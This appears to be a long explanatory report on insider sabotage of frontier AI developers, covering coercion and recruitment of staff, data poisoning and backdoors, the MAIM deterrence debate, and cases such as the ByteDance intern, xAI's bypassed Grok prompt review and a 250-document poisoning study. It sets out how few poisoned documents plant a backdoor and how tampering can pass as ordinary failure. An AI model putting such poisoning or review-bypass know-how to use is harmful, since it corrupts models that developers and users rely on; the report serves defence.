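# Sabotage of AI development through its staff: social engineering, honey traps, blackmail, political pressure and the defences against them

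## What it means to sabotage an AI developer through its staff

Sabotage of an AI developer means deliberately degrading, delaying or corrupting an AI model or the work that produces it. An attacker can break into the developer's networks from outside or work through an insider, a person with authorised access to the organisation's systems, premises or information. Insiders are useful because they are already past the controls that keep strangers out, and often know which of those controls are weak. The most valuable targets are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

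In one invented case, an engineer who helps run training at a frontier developer gets a message from a man who knows where her parents live, in a country she left ten years ago. He wants her to alter one setting in next week's training run, a value her team changes several times a month anyway, and says her parents will have no further trouble if she does. He does not want her to copy anything. The change takes her less than a minute. Two months later, the finished model is somewhat worse at programming than the team had forecast. Her colleagues spend three weeks looking for the reason, find two plausible ones, and move on to the next model.

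### How developers make a model, and who touches it

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The training pipeline is the sequence of data, code, computing and tests that produces the weights. The stages are much the same at every company, though companies divide the work differently and one person often works on several stages.

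| Stage | What happens | Staff who usually touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer gathers text, code and images from the internet and from suppliers; software filters remove spam, duplicates and harmful material | Data engineers, researchers who write the filters, employees of outside data suppliers |
| Pre-training | The model learns to predict this data, over weeks or months, on thousands of chips | Pre-training researchers, engineers who maintain the training code, operators of the computing cluster |
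| Later training (post-training) | Selected examples, human ratings and automatically marked exercises turn the raw model into a usable assistant | Post-training researchers, authors of the exercises, hired raters |
| Evaluation | Tests measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour | Evaluation engineers, safety researchers, outside testers |
| Release | The developer copies the approved weights to the servers that answer customers | Deployment engineers, security staff, the managers who sign off |

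How much an attacker needs an insider depends on the stage of training. Much pre-training data comes from the public internet, so an outsider can attempt data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to teach the model unwanted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a study of covert tampering with AI models, call this "spray and pray" because the outsider cannot control whether the text survives the filters or has the intended effect. Most data for later training comes from private sources, so the attacker generally needs an insider, who can also read the filters and shape the material to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect, though they offer no measurement, that developers check this later data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

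### Theft, sabotage and delay

Information security traditionally protects three properties of a system: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it works when needed). Stealing model weights is a loss of confidentiality, because the developer still has a sound model but somebody else has it too. Corrupting a model is a loss of integrity, and the developer may go on using and selling the damaged version. A company that watches closely for large files leaving its network can still miss an employee who alters a file in place. Such monitoring would not have caught the engineer in the invented case, who copied nothing.

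Theft has had more attention than sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne cite a report by RAND, an American research organisation, that sets out a threat model and defences for the secrecy of model weights, but they find no equivalent framework for integrity.

A saboteur can damage integrity by weakening the model, making it less accurate, less reliable or more expensive to run. They can also give it concealed behaviour, such as a backdoor or a hidden loyalty. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase or a type of document. A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" only for weakening a model and call concealed behaviour "subversion", but insider-risk work usually uses "sabotage" more broadly, to cover both.

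Sabotage can also do harm by delaying a model, even if the finished model is sound. An insider can slow development and make it more expensive by introducing faults or inefficiencies into the computing systems. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks out of their analysis but consider them "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the United States and China, where one side might gain more from delaying the other by a few months than from obtaining a copy of its model.

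Official definitions of insider sabotage only partly fit the sabotage of AI development. *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning*, a course from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), lists sabotage separately from theft of information and gives the deletion of vital databases as its example. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), mentions damaged equipment and deleted code. People notice a missing database within hours, but a corrupted model is harder to spot because it goes on answering questions. NPSA also has a category for giving a third party access, since an insider may leave the tampering to someone else.

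### Why sabotage can look like an ordinary failure

Machine-learning research often produces disappointing results, because many of the changes teams try to data, code and settings do nothing or make the results worse. Nobody knows exactly how good a given model should have been, so a shortfall has many possible innocent explanations, and the people best placed to judge them are those who ran the training.

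Banerjee and Aarne are more optimistic about plain degradation, which they think developers can detect fairly easily with performance monitoring and standard tests. In their example, someone adds random noise to a model's weights. The loss, a running measure of the model's prediction errors, jumps at once, and comparing the model with earlier saved copies exposes the tampering. This argument is convincing when a sound earlier copy exists, but weaker when someone changes the data or settings before the run begins, because then the whole record comes from the damaged run. A drop in performance also does not reveal its cause. Banerjee and Aarne note that training twice with the same data and code need not produce the same model. Auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out sabotage.

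Concealed behaviour is harder to find because the model will look healthy in any test that doesn't include the trigger. An attacker may also need very little poisoned material. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At an average of 1,150 tokens, or word fragments, per document, that is about 287,000 tokens. Banerjee and Aarne apply this figure to a hypothetical frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, but those 287 million tokens are still only 0.00029% of the data. The calculation assumes that a result from fairly small models holds for one several hundred times larger. An insider who can add documents after the filter has run would not need to plant the extra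 material.

All this makes it hard to say how common such sabotage is. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which extends the study of human insiders to AI systems, argues that organisations systematically underestimate covert insider activity because they are reassured by an absence of evidence. This is probably right, but a failed training run is not evidence of sabotage, and a company that treated every bad result as suspicious would soon alienate its staff.

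### Five routes to a harmful insider

Until May 2023, NPSA defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Its definition now covers anyone who has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of the organisation's resources, partly because its research showed that people also cause harm without intending to. CISA's definition is almost identical. Insider risk is therefore the chance that an insider causes harm, whether on purpose, under pressure or unknowingly. Paul Martin, a former head of NPSA's predecessor, warns in *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that careless use of "insider" in this neutral sense can give employees the impression that nobody trusts them.

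Martin and Mercer sort insiders by several characteristics. The three that matter most here are whether the person meant harm before joining, whether someone outside directs or coerces them, and whether they know their actions are harmful. Together these give five routes to sabotage, and a defence that works well against one can be useless against another.

A planted insider joins to do harm, usually for a foreign state or a competitor. One example is an applicant with a borrowed identity and an invented career. The natural defence is vetting, which checks a person's identity, history and vulnerabilities. A recruiter may expose such an applicant by phoning the supposed former employer on a number found independently. But Martin and Mercer report that this kind of infiltration is less common. Most known insiders turned after they were hired, and vetting before hiring cannot detect an intention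 that a person has not yet formed.

Recruited insiders join honestly and later agree to work for someone else. A researcher might accept generous fees for "consulting", answer some harmless questions, and only then learn what the client really wants. The useful defence here is a contact report, in which an employee tells the security team about a suspicious approach or relationship, made when the first odd payment arrives. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) examined a collection of malicious-insider cases. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders (14.0%), and 21.3% had colluded with at least one outsider. These figures cover only insiders who were caught, and the recruits of a competent intelligence service are presumably the hardest to catch.

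Coercion works by threatening a person or their family, reputation or legal status. The engineer with parents abroad is an example. Warnings about dismissal and prosecution might deter a greedy colleague, but they give her another reason to keep quiet. She needs someone at work she can tell without losing her job.

Some insiders act without outside encouragement, out of grievance, conviction or a wish for money. For example, an engineer who leaves after a bitter dispute may find that his login still works. Closing his accounts on the day he leaves prevents this, whatever his motive. According to a 2013 Dark Reading column on a Verizon data breach report, former employees made up more than half of the insiders who committed IT sabotage, and they got back in through hidden access or accounts that nobody had disabled. Sources differ on motive. Security Magazine described revenge after a negative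 event at work as the most frequently reported motive in attacks on critical infrastructure, in contrast to banking and finance. Carnegie Mellon University found signs of disgruntlement in only 4.6% of its cases. Differences in the mix of industries and in what investigators recorded may explain some of that gap.

Finally, people can do harm without knowing it. Social engineering means deceiving someone into granting access or acting against their employer's interest. For example, an attacker posing as a colleague might message an engineer and ask him to add a poisoned dataset to the next day's training run. The engineer doesn't know he has done anything wrong and has no unexplained income, so a search for suspicious employees would miss him. Calling the colleague to confirm the request would have stopped the attack.

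One route can turn into another. A recruit who tries to stop may find that the friendly client has kept records of every payment and will now use them to coerce him or her. It therefore helps to have some defences that do not depend on motive. NPSA's course teaches that a deliberate insider act requires capability, opportunity and motivation. Employers can rarely see motivation clearly, but they decide how much opportunity each job gives.

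### What an insider-risk programme consists of

An insider-risk programme combines vetting, training, access rules, monitoring and response to reduce insider risk. Martin and Mercer separate measures taken before an organisation trusts a person, chiefly vetting, from those that continue for as long as the person has access, such as monitoring and confidential channels for raising concerns. Governance and workplace culture support both.

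NPSA's more concrete *Insider Risk Mitigation Framework* starts with visible support from the board and an assessment of the security risk in each role, so that spending goes where the potential damage is greatest. It then adds policies, employment screening, physical and technical controls, staff training, regular review, and fair procedures for investigation and discipline. In January 2026, CISA advised organisations to build a team for this work from security, legal, human resources and operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. CISA also revised its main guide for insider-risk programmes in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the additions cover remote work, the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, and departures on bad terms.

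All of this originated outside AI companies, much of it in government security clearance, the system states use to decide whom to trust with secrets. In the United States, DCSA, the Pentagon agency that supervises private contractors with access to classified information, requires their programmes to gather, integrate and report signs of insider threat (DCSA, 2026). A known weakness of clearance is that it assesses people only at intervals. Martin notes in the RUSI commentary that British policy allows ten years between formal reviews of the ordinary Security Clearance and seven for the highest level, and that backlogs lengthen these intervals further.

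Nuclear facilities offer a closer parallel, because their security staff have long had to plan for insiders who might steal material or damage the plant. Their experience is difficult to learn from, since operators are reluctant to publish embarrassing incidents. Other controls come from banks' work against fraud, such as having one employee enter a payment and another release it. Banks can also find missing money by reconciling their accounts, but model training has no real equivalent of that check.

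It is uncertain how well these borrowed methods work, even in fields that have long used them. Martin, who used to run the British authority that issues the guidance, writes that some customs of personnel security have "a remarkably thin evidence base", and that some published lists of warning signs appear to rest on little more than guesswork. He and Mercer say much the same in their joint paper, so the two sources are not independent.

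## Who has a motive, and what the recorded cases show

How much protection an AI developer's staff need depends on who would want to damage a model and how often anyone has tried. It is easy to argue that rival governments, at least, have a motive. Few attempts are on record, and most of those involve theft rather than sabotage.

### Why a rival state might sabotage an AI project

The best-known version of the argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data supplier Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if only one state had it, that state might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everybody.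 Either outcome would harm its rivals, so they have reason to act before the project is finished.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that sabotaging an AI project is fairly easy. They conclude that any government that seeks dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that this expectation will restrain governments, much as the fear of nuclear war did after 1945. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that governments should make it more stable through inspections and a shared understanding of which attacks are more serious.

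They list the means of attack in rising order of severity. The first is spying on a developer's internal messages, staff devices and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, in which "well-placed or extorted insiders" tamper with model weights, training data or chip factories while hackers quietly degrade the training process. Open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants come next, followed by physical strikes and then wider hostilities. They give no further detail in their chapter on deterrence about how a state would extort anyone.

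They also observe that burying data centres to protect them from missiles would take a government several extra years and hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave them exposed to insiders and hackers. So the better a developer protects its buildings and networks, the more attractive its staff seem to become as a way in.

All of this is a forecast based on incentives. As precedents, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States never carried out the plan against China, and neither case involved an AI developer.

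### The objections, and the reply

A government can act on this logic only if it can tell how close its rival is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it can. Satellite images can show data centres but not better algorithms. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost far less to develop than leading American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. Work on superintelligence may also be spread over many laboratories and advance faster than spies can report.

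Arnold fears two kinds of error. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for dominance and order sabotage. Or they might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. More spying would make both errors less likely, but it would also be dangerous because the rival cannot tell whether a spy is watching for a threat or stealing the research.

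In a review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney adds that no single event marks the moment when a project becomes intolerable. The leading country can enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step looks like a reason to attack. The other side may also hold back because it fears war between nuclear powers, or because it expects to catch up.

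Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he estimates a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The 42% chance of the first two matters more for protecting staff, because the attacks would do harm whether or not the United States backed down.

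These are one person's judgements, and they cover attacks of every kind. Delaney's list of methods includes cyberattacks, hiring local criminals to damage data centres, killing leading researchers and nuclear strikes, but not coercing employees. His six-month threshold also excludes smaller acts of sabotage, such as spoiling a training run and delaying a developer by three weeks.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened states to act early anyway, and that inspections would improve visibility. Their threshold is fully automated AI research, with a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation. They say most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence, which is enough time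 to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that thresholds need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be. On escalation, Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with limited attacks, which would warn the rival that it had gone too far.

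Covert sabotage by an insider is poorly suited to deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of attack deters even if nobody can prove who carried it out, but the victim must know that an attack happened. A developer that blames a failed training run on bad luck has received no warning. Secret sabotage therefore suits a state that wants to gain time better than one that wants to send a warning, which has reason to choose a visible attack.

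These objections are good reasons to doubt MAIM as a policy but weaker reasons for a developer to feel safe, because much of the debate is about whether mutual sabotage would keep the peace. If Arnold's false alarm happened, a company that had done nothing unusual would be sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on rival developers and prepare attacks on them, since this is their job even in calm times. Both they and Arnold describe security at leading laboratories as lax.

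### When theft is the better choice

A state that has infiltrated an AI developer usually has good reason to copy the research and leave everything working. Access to American AI research helps a foreign rival close a technological gap without the cost and time of developing the technology itself (Defense One, 2026). Sabotage gives the attacker nothing it can use, and may ruin a source that would have supplied secrets for years.

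Sabotage becomes more attractive relative to theft when a stolen model would be of little use. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States, and that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to attack. States can also try to delay AI development without approaching a developer's staff. According to FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think-tank, OpenAI found operators working on Beijing's behalf who were covertly trying to manipulate the American debate about AI. Such a campaign is cheaper than recruiting an engineer and does the state less harm if exposed.

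Competing companies have a weaker motive for sabotage. A company that secretly damaged a rival's model would risk prosecution and ruin, and would have to share the customers its rival lost with its other competitors. Spying makes more commercial sense. Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google*, an Italian summary of a New York Times investigation, names competitors alongside China, Russia and the Gulf states as sources of espionage against American technology companies.

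Competitors can do some of their copying without an insider. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes distillation, in which a company collects one model's answers and uses them to train another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese firms of doing this covertly, and Anthropic's report describes three firms using more than 24,000 accounts. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* adds xAI to the companies reporting such attacks. Distillation yields only a model's answers, so anyone who wants the weights or the training methods must still break in or find an employee who will help.

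Criminals want money, which they can get by selling stolen secrets or by disrupting a company openly and demanding payment to stop. A hidden fault in a model earns them nothing unless somebody has ordered it, so they matter for sabotage mainly as contractors. Delaney imagines a state hiring local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. The same people could frighten an employee without revealing, or even knowing, who hired them.

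Aggrieved employees can have a motive for sabotage even if they have nothing to sell. A researcher who believes that a manager has stolen credit for her work may simply want the manager's project to fail. A copy of the weights wouldn't help her do that, and she already has the access she needs. Theft is more likely to come from a colleague who is leaving on good terms for a competitor and wants to take something useful to the new job.

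People who oppose advanced AI on principle, for instance because they think it could kill everyone, have the clearest reason to prefer sabotage to theft, since theft would create a second copy of a dangerous model. But covert sabotage does little for their aim either, because the developer will probably just train the model again, and people won't be persuaded by a fault they don't know about. Resigning in public or going to a regulator achieves more at less risk. An employer that treats criticism of AI as a warning sign is likely to drive away the people who would have reported a dangerous model.

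### The public cases at AI companies

The public cases fit this pattern, and the target was usually information. The first entry in the table is based on Toner, and the entries on Google, OpenAI and Palantir are based on Key4biz.

| Kind of act | Example | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from outside | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models | The accused are Chinese companies |
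| Theft by an insider | A Google employee took more than 2,000 confidential files about the company's data-centre network | The employee had ties to China |
| Eavesdropping | Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, of hiding a recorder in an executives' meeting room; he has pleaded not guilty | Prosecutors say they have no evidence of one |
| Sabotage | ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, accused an intern in 2024 of interfering with model training | None publicly known |
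| Intimidation | American authorities accuse a man of following and intimidating a Palantir employee | Investigators allege that he acted on Russian instructions |

The Palantir case is the closest to state coercion. Palantir sells data-analysis software and is not a frontier AI developer. Investigators say the aim was to intimidate its staff because the company supports Ukraine, and Key4biz mentions no demand that the woman tamper with anything. If the allegation is true, a state was willing to have an employee of an American technology company followed and threatened, which is an important part of what coerced sabotage would require.

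As of early October 2026, no publicly known case shows a foreign state coercing an AI researcher into sabotaging a model. Such a case might stay hidden because the employee would fear both the blackmailer and the employer, and the developer might mistake the damage for an ordinary failure or choose not to disclose the sabotage. Prosecutors might also leave it out of the charges if they can't prove it. According to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*, Alfozan is charged only under a federal law on recording, not with stealing secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

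Which cases come to light also depends on how hard governments look for them. Key4biz reports that the Trump administration dismantled the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, set up under President Biden to pursue theft of strategic technology and export violations. The strike force had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The White House rejects the criticism and claims a 42% rise in counter-intelligence arrests in 2025.

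How much the absence of public cases proves depends on how often coerced sabotage becomes public. If each case independently had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be 59% (0.9⁵) with five cases and about 4% with thirty. The absence of public cases would then make dozens of hidden ones unlikely, but it would be compatible with a handful. If the chance were one in fifty, all thirty would stay hidden 55% of the time. Nobody knows the real rate, but it is probably lower for sabotage than for theft, because copied files leave records that investigators know how to read.

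Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI laboratories, NDTV reports. He may well be right, but the presence of spies who read documents would be weak evidence that employees are corrupting training runs.

### What studies of caught insiders found

Government and industry have far more cases than AI companies do. Katherine Herbig of PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre for personnel security, compiled the main series on Americans who spied against their own country. Her *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) covers 173 people between 1947 and 2007, and a 2017 sequel extends the series to 209 people and to 2015. In the 2008 study, about two-thirds of those who had started spying since 1990 volunteered. Foreign intelligence services, or sometimes friends and relatives, recruited the others. About 80% of the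 post-1990 group received no money. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive than in earlier decades, while coercion was rare.

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), which later became NPSA, studied a wider range of harm. Its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) analysed more than 120 cases from British public and private organisations. In 76% of them the insider acted on their own initiative after joining, and in 6% the insider had joined to do harm. Outsiders presumably recruited or exploited most of the remaining 18% or so after they were hired. That would be close to Carnegie Mellon University's 14.0%, although the two studies defined their cases differently.

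CPNI gave the main motives as financial gain (47%), ideology (20%), a desire for recognition (14%), loyalty to friends, family or country (14%) and revenge (6%). Coercion was not a separate category, so an employee who gave way to protect his parents might be counted under loyalty. The study also found that 42% of cases involved "process corruption", the improper alteration of an internal process or system. Much of that was probably fraud, but tampering with a training run would also fall into this category.

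Like Carnegie Mellon University's figures, these cover only insiders who were caught, so they probably include too large a share of amateurs. A volunteer who offers secrets to a foreign embassy, for example, may be caught in an undercover operation. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a developer should worry most about people who start on their own, less about recruitment and very little about coercion.

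The distortion can be large. In a hypothetical group of 100 insiders, 70 acted alone and a foreign service recruited or coerced the other 30. If investigators catch half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will record 35 people who acted alone and three who did not. Recruitment and coercion would then account for 30% of all cases but about 8% of the recorded ones.

Coercion is especially hard to count, because victims may hide threats to protect relatives, and defendants who were never threatened may claim they were in the hope of a lighter sentence. The low share of coercion in the old cases in Herbig's series also may not apply to frontier AI developers. Most of the people in that series came from the American armed forces, government or defence contractors, which prefer to hire citizens and ask about foreign ties. AI developers recruit researchers from all over the world,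 some of whom have family within reach of a government that might threaten them.

None of these studies gives a base rate, the share of all staff who are malicious or coerced. A sample made up only of insiders who did harm can show how often money was their motive, but not whether one employee in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand will do harm.

### How often foreign organisations approach people

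DCSA, the Pentagon's agency for contractor security, counts attempts as well as successes. According to ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026), contractors' facilities sent the agency more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal year 2025. DCSA identified roughly 2,900 incidents from these reports in which foreign entities sought sensitive information or technology. Key4biz reports an increase of about 7% over the previous year.

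The most common method, used in 28% of incidents, was to exploit experts, often by asking them for a consultation or peer review or inviting them to a conference. Email was the most common means of contact (30%), followed by academic CVs (15%) and web forms (14%). Submitting CVs had been the leading method a year earlier, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*. East Asia and the Pacific accounted for 48% of the reporting, and the Near East for 19%. In several regions, approaches came most often from commercial companies, some of which were fronts or intermediaries, so a company's name on an invitation is little reassurance.

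These counts cover contractors and universities that the American government has approved to handle classified information. They do not measure approaches to AI companies. DCSA lists AI-enabled software among the things foreign entities wanted, but the three most targeted categories were services and other products, electronics, and aeronautic systems. The incidents were attempts to obtain something, so the counts do not measure how often sabotage or coercion occurs.

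The methods in the recorded cases probably apply to AI companies better than the numbers do, since a flattering request for expert advice works on a machine-learning researcher as well as on an aircraft engineer. A developer that wants to know how often outsiders approach its staff will have to count its own contact reports. In the first year or two, a rising count may only mean that employees have begun to trust the people who receive the reports.

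## Identify the staff who could corrupt a model

An attacker who works through staff needs someone who can change the model, the data it learns from or the tests it has to pass. A good way to find these people is to list the changes that would do most harm and then look up who can make each one. This works better than using an organisation chart, which shows who gives orders but not who can edit a file.

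### List the changes, then the people

A few engineers from different teams can draft the list of changes in an afternoon. For each system, they ask how much damage a deliberate change could do before anyone noticed. The list should cover at least seven areas.

| Area | Harm from a deliberate change | People who are easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns falsehoods or unwanted behaviour | Authors of the data filters; anyone who can write to shared storage |
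| Training code and settings | The run fails, wastes computing power or produces a weaker model | Interns; researchers on other teams who share the code |
| Reward and grading systems, which score the model's answers in later training | The model learns to do whatever the faulty score rewards | Authors of single exercises; whoever writes the raters' instructions |
| Evaluations | The company releases a dangerous model or distrusts a sound one | The engineer who maintains the marking software; outside testers |
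| Release settings | Every customer gets altered behaviour at once | On-call and night staff |
| Computing infrastructure | Data disappears, or training slows or stops | Administrators; people who have moved teams but kept their access |
| Outside suppliers | Faulty data or software arrives looking like normal work | The supplier's subcontractors and temporary staff |

Some of these people never touch the model. An evaluation engineer can cause a bad release by changing how a test is marked, and someone who weakens a data filter lets through data that others have poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that a second person authorise any update to the filters, and that developers examine data from outside suppliers more closely than their own.

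Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an insider who replaces the whole weights file with a model trained elsewhere than about one who alters the finished weights, since saved copies would expose the alteration. A developer can catch the swap by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the approved version. The staff who could corrupt a model therefore include those who copy weights to the servers and anyone who can change the record of approved fingerprints.

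The names of staff who could corrupt a model should come from each system's permission records, because managers often don't know who has access. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes a Beijing technology company that moved its short-drama department to new servers and told staff three times that they would lose access to the old ones. An engineer surnamed Wang acknowledged the message, but on 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old servers with his old password and ordered the deletion of another department's files.

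Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, by which time 89 terabytes of training material and models were gone. Wang said he had thought the files were useless, but prosecutors concluded that he was making room to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. A list based on job titles would not have included a short-drama engineer as a risk to the games department.

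The list should also include the people who can grant access or reset passwords, and those who cover for a colleague on holiday. If an AI agent can edit the training code, whoever instructs the agent can in effect edit it too.

A developer that has already listed the staff who could leak its secrets needs to check separately who could corrupt a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on the theft of research ideas (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some ideas away. A researcher who sits in on design meetings may therefore be a serious theft risk but unable to alter a training run, while the technician who maintains the storage system may be able to alter a run without being a serious theft risk.

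### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. Fortune (2024) reported that some posts put the damage at up to $10 million, while others claimed that the intern had sat in meetings about the problem "pretending to be clueless". According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance said claims that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and cost millions of dollars were exaggerated. It also denied any effect on its online services or commercial projects.

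ByteDance had ended the internship that August. On 5 November it told employees in an internal notice that the intern had written and altered code in June and July to attack his team's research runs, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out resources, according to iFeng's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). Company insiders told iFeng that ByteDance sued partly because he had repeatedly denied this, blamed another intern and complained to the police about the rumours. TechNode (2024) reported that the company asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that suing an intern for such a large sum is unusual in China.

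The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about 6% of the damages it had sought, and ordered the intern to forfeit his pay. It treated the matter as a breach of contract, not a crime, according to Yang (2026) in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

In a podcast on 12 October 2026, the former intern, Tian Keyu, said that another intern kept stopping colleagues' jobs and that managers did nothing about it. He said he therefore had a chatbot write a program that stopped or froze that intern's jobs, and used it about five times in roughly ten days. He apologised to ByteDance and accepts the damages, but denies having "poisoned" anything.

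Former colleagues published a long rebuttal on the day the podcast came out. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) reports that five of them gave their names. They say the interference lasted from March 2024 until the end of July and damaged an image-generation project and a video project. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) finds Tian's motive hard to reconcile with this account, since the image project used fewer than a hundred GPUs at a time when nobody was monopolising them. Huxiu also cautions that the rebuttal is one side's version and that Tian had not yet answered it. iFeng checked the backgrounds of three witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on the video project. This makes the witnesses more likely to be genuine but doesn't confirm their allegations.

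Accounts differ on whether the interference lasted ten days, two months or nearly five months, but nobody disputes that an intern could interfere with a colleague's training jobs. He had been at ByteDance since 2021, long enough for him to gain a lot of access and for everyone to stop thinking about it.

### Grok's instructions

Tampering with a training run takes some skill, but anyone who can edit a release setting, such as the system prompt, may need to write only one sentence. The system prompt is the set of instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X. Grok began to give answers that included theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa.

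xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, against company policy. It said it had reversed the change and that somebody had "circumvented" its review process for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not say who was responsible, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* points out. The Decoder recalls that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed an earlier change on a former OpenAI employee.

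IT-Online lists the checks that xAI promised:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add measures to stop employees changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to problems with Grok's answers.

All this is xAI's own account, and the company gave no motive. If it is accurate, xAI already had a review rule and somebody got round it. A developer counting the people who would see a change should leave out any reviewer whom the person making the change can bypass. Publishing the prompt is a useful check only if the published text is the one in use.

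People noticed the change quickly because Grok was posting its odd answers in public. xAI explained it within about two days, and restoring the old prompt was enough to undo it. A fault in the training data would have been much harder to trace and could have required retraining part of the model.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

The 250-document experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The experiment tested whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. If attackers needed a fixed share, the attack would become harder as models and their datasets grew.

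They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice the amount of clean data. They trained each combination three times, which gave 72 models. The backdoor was harmless. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish when it met a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

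The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

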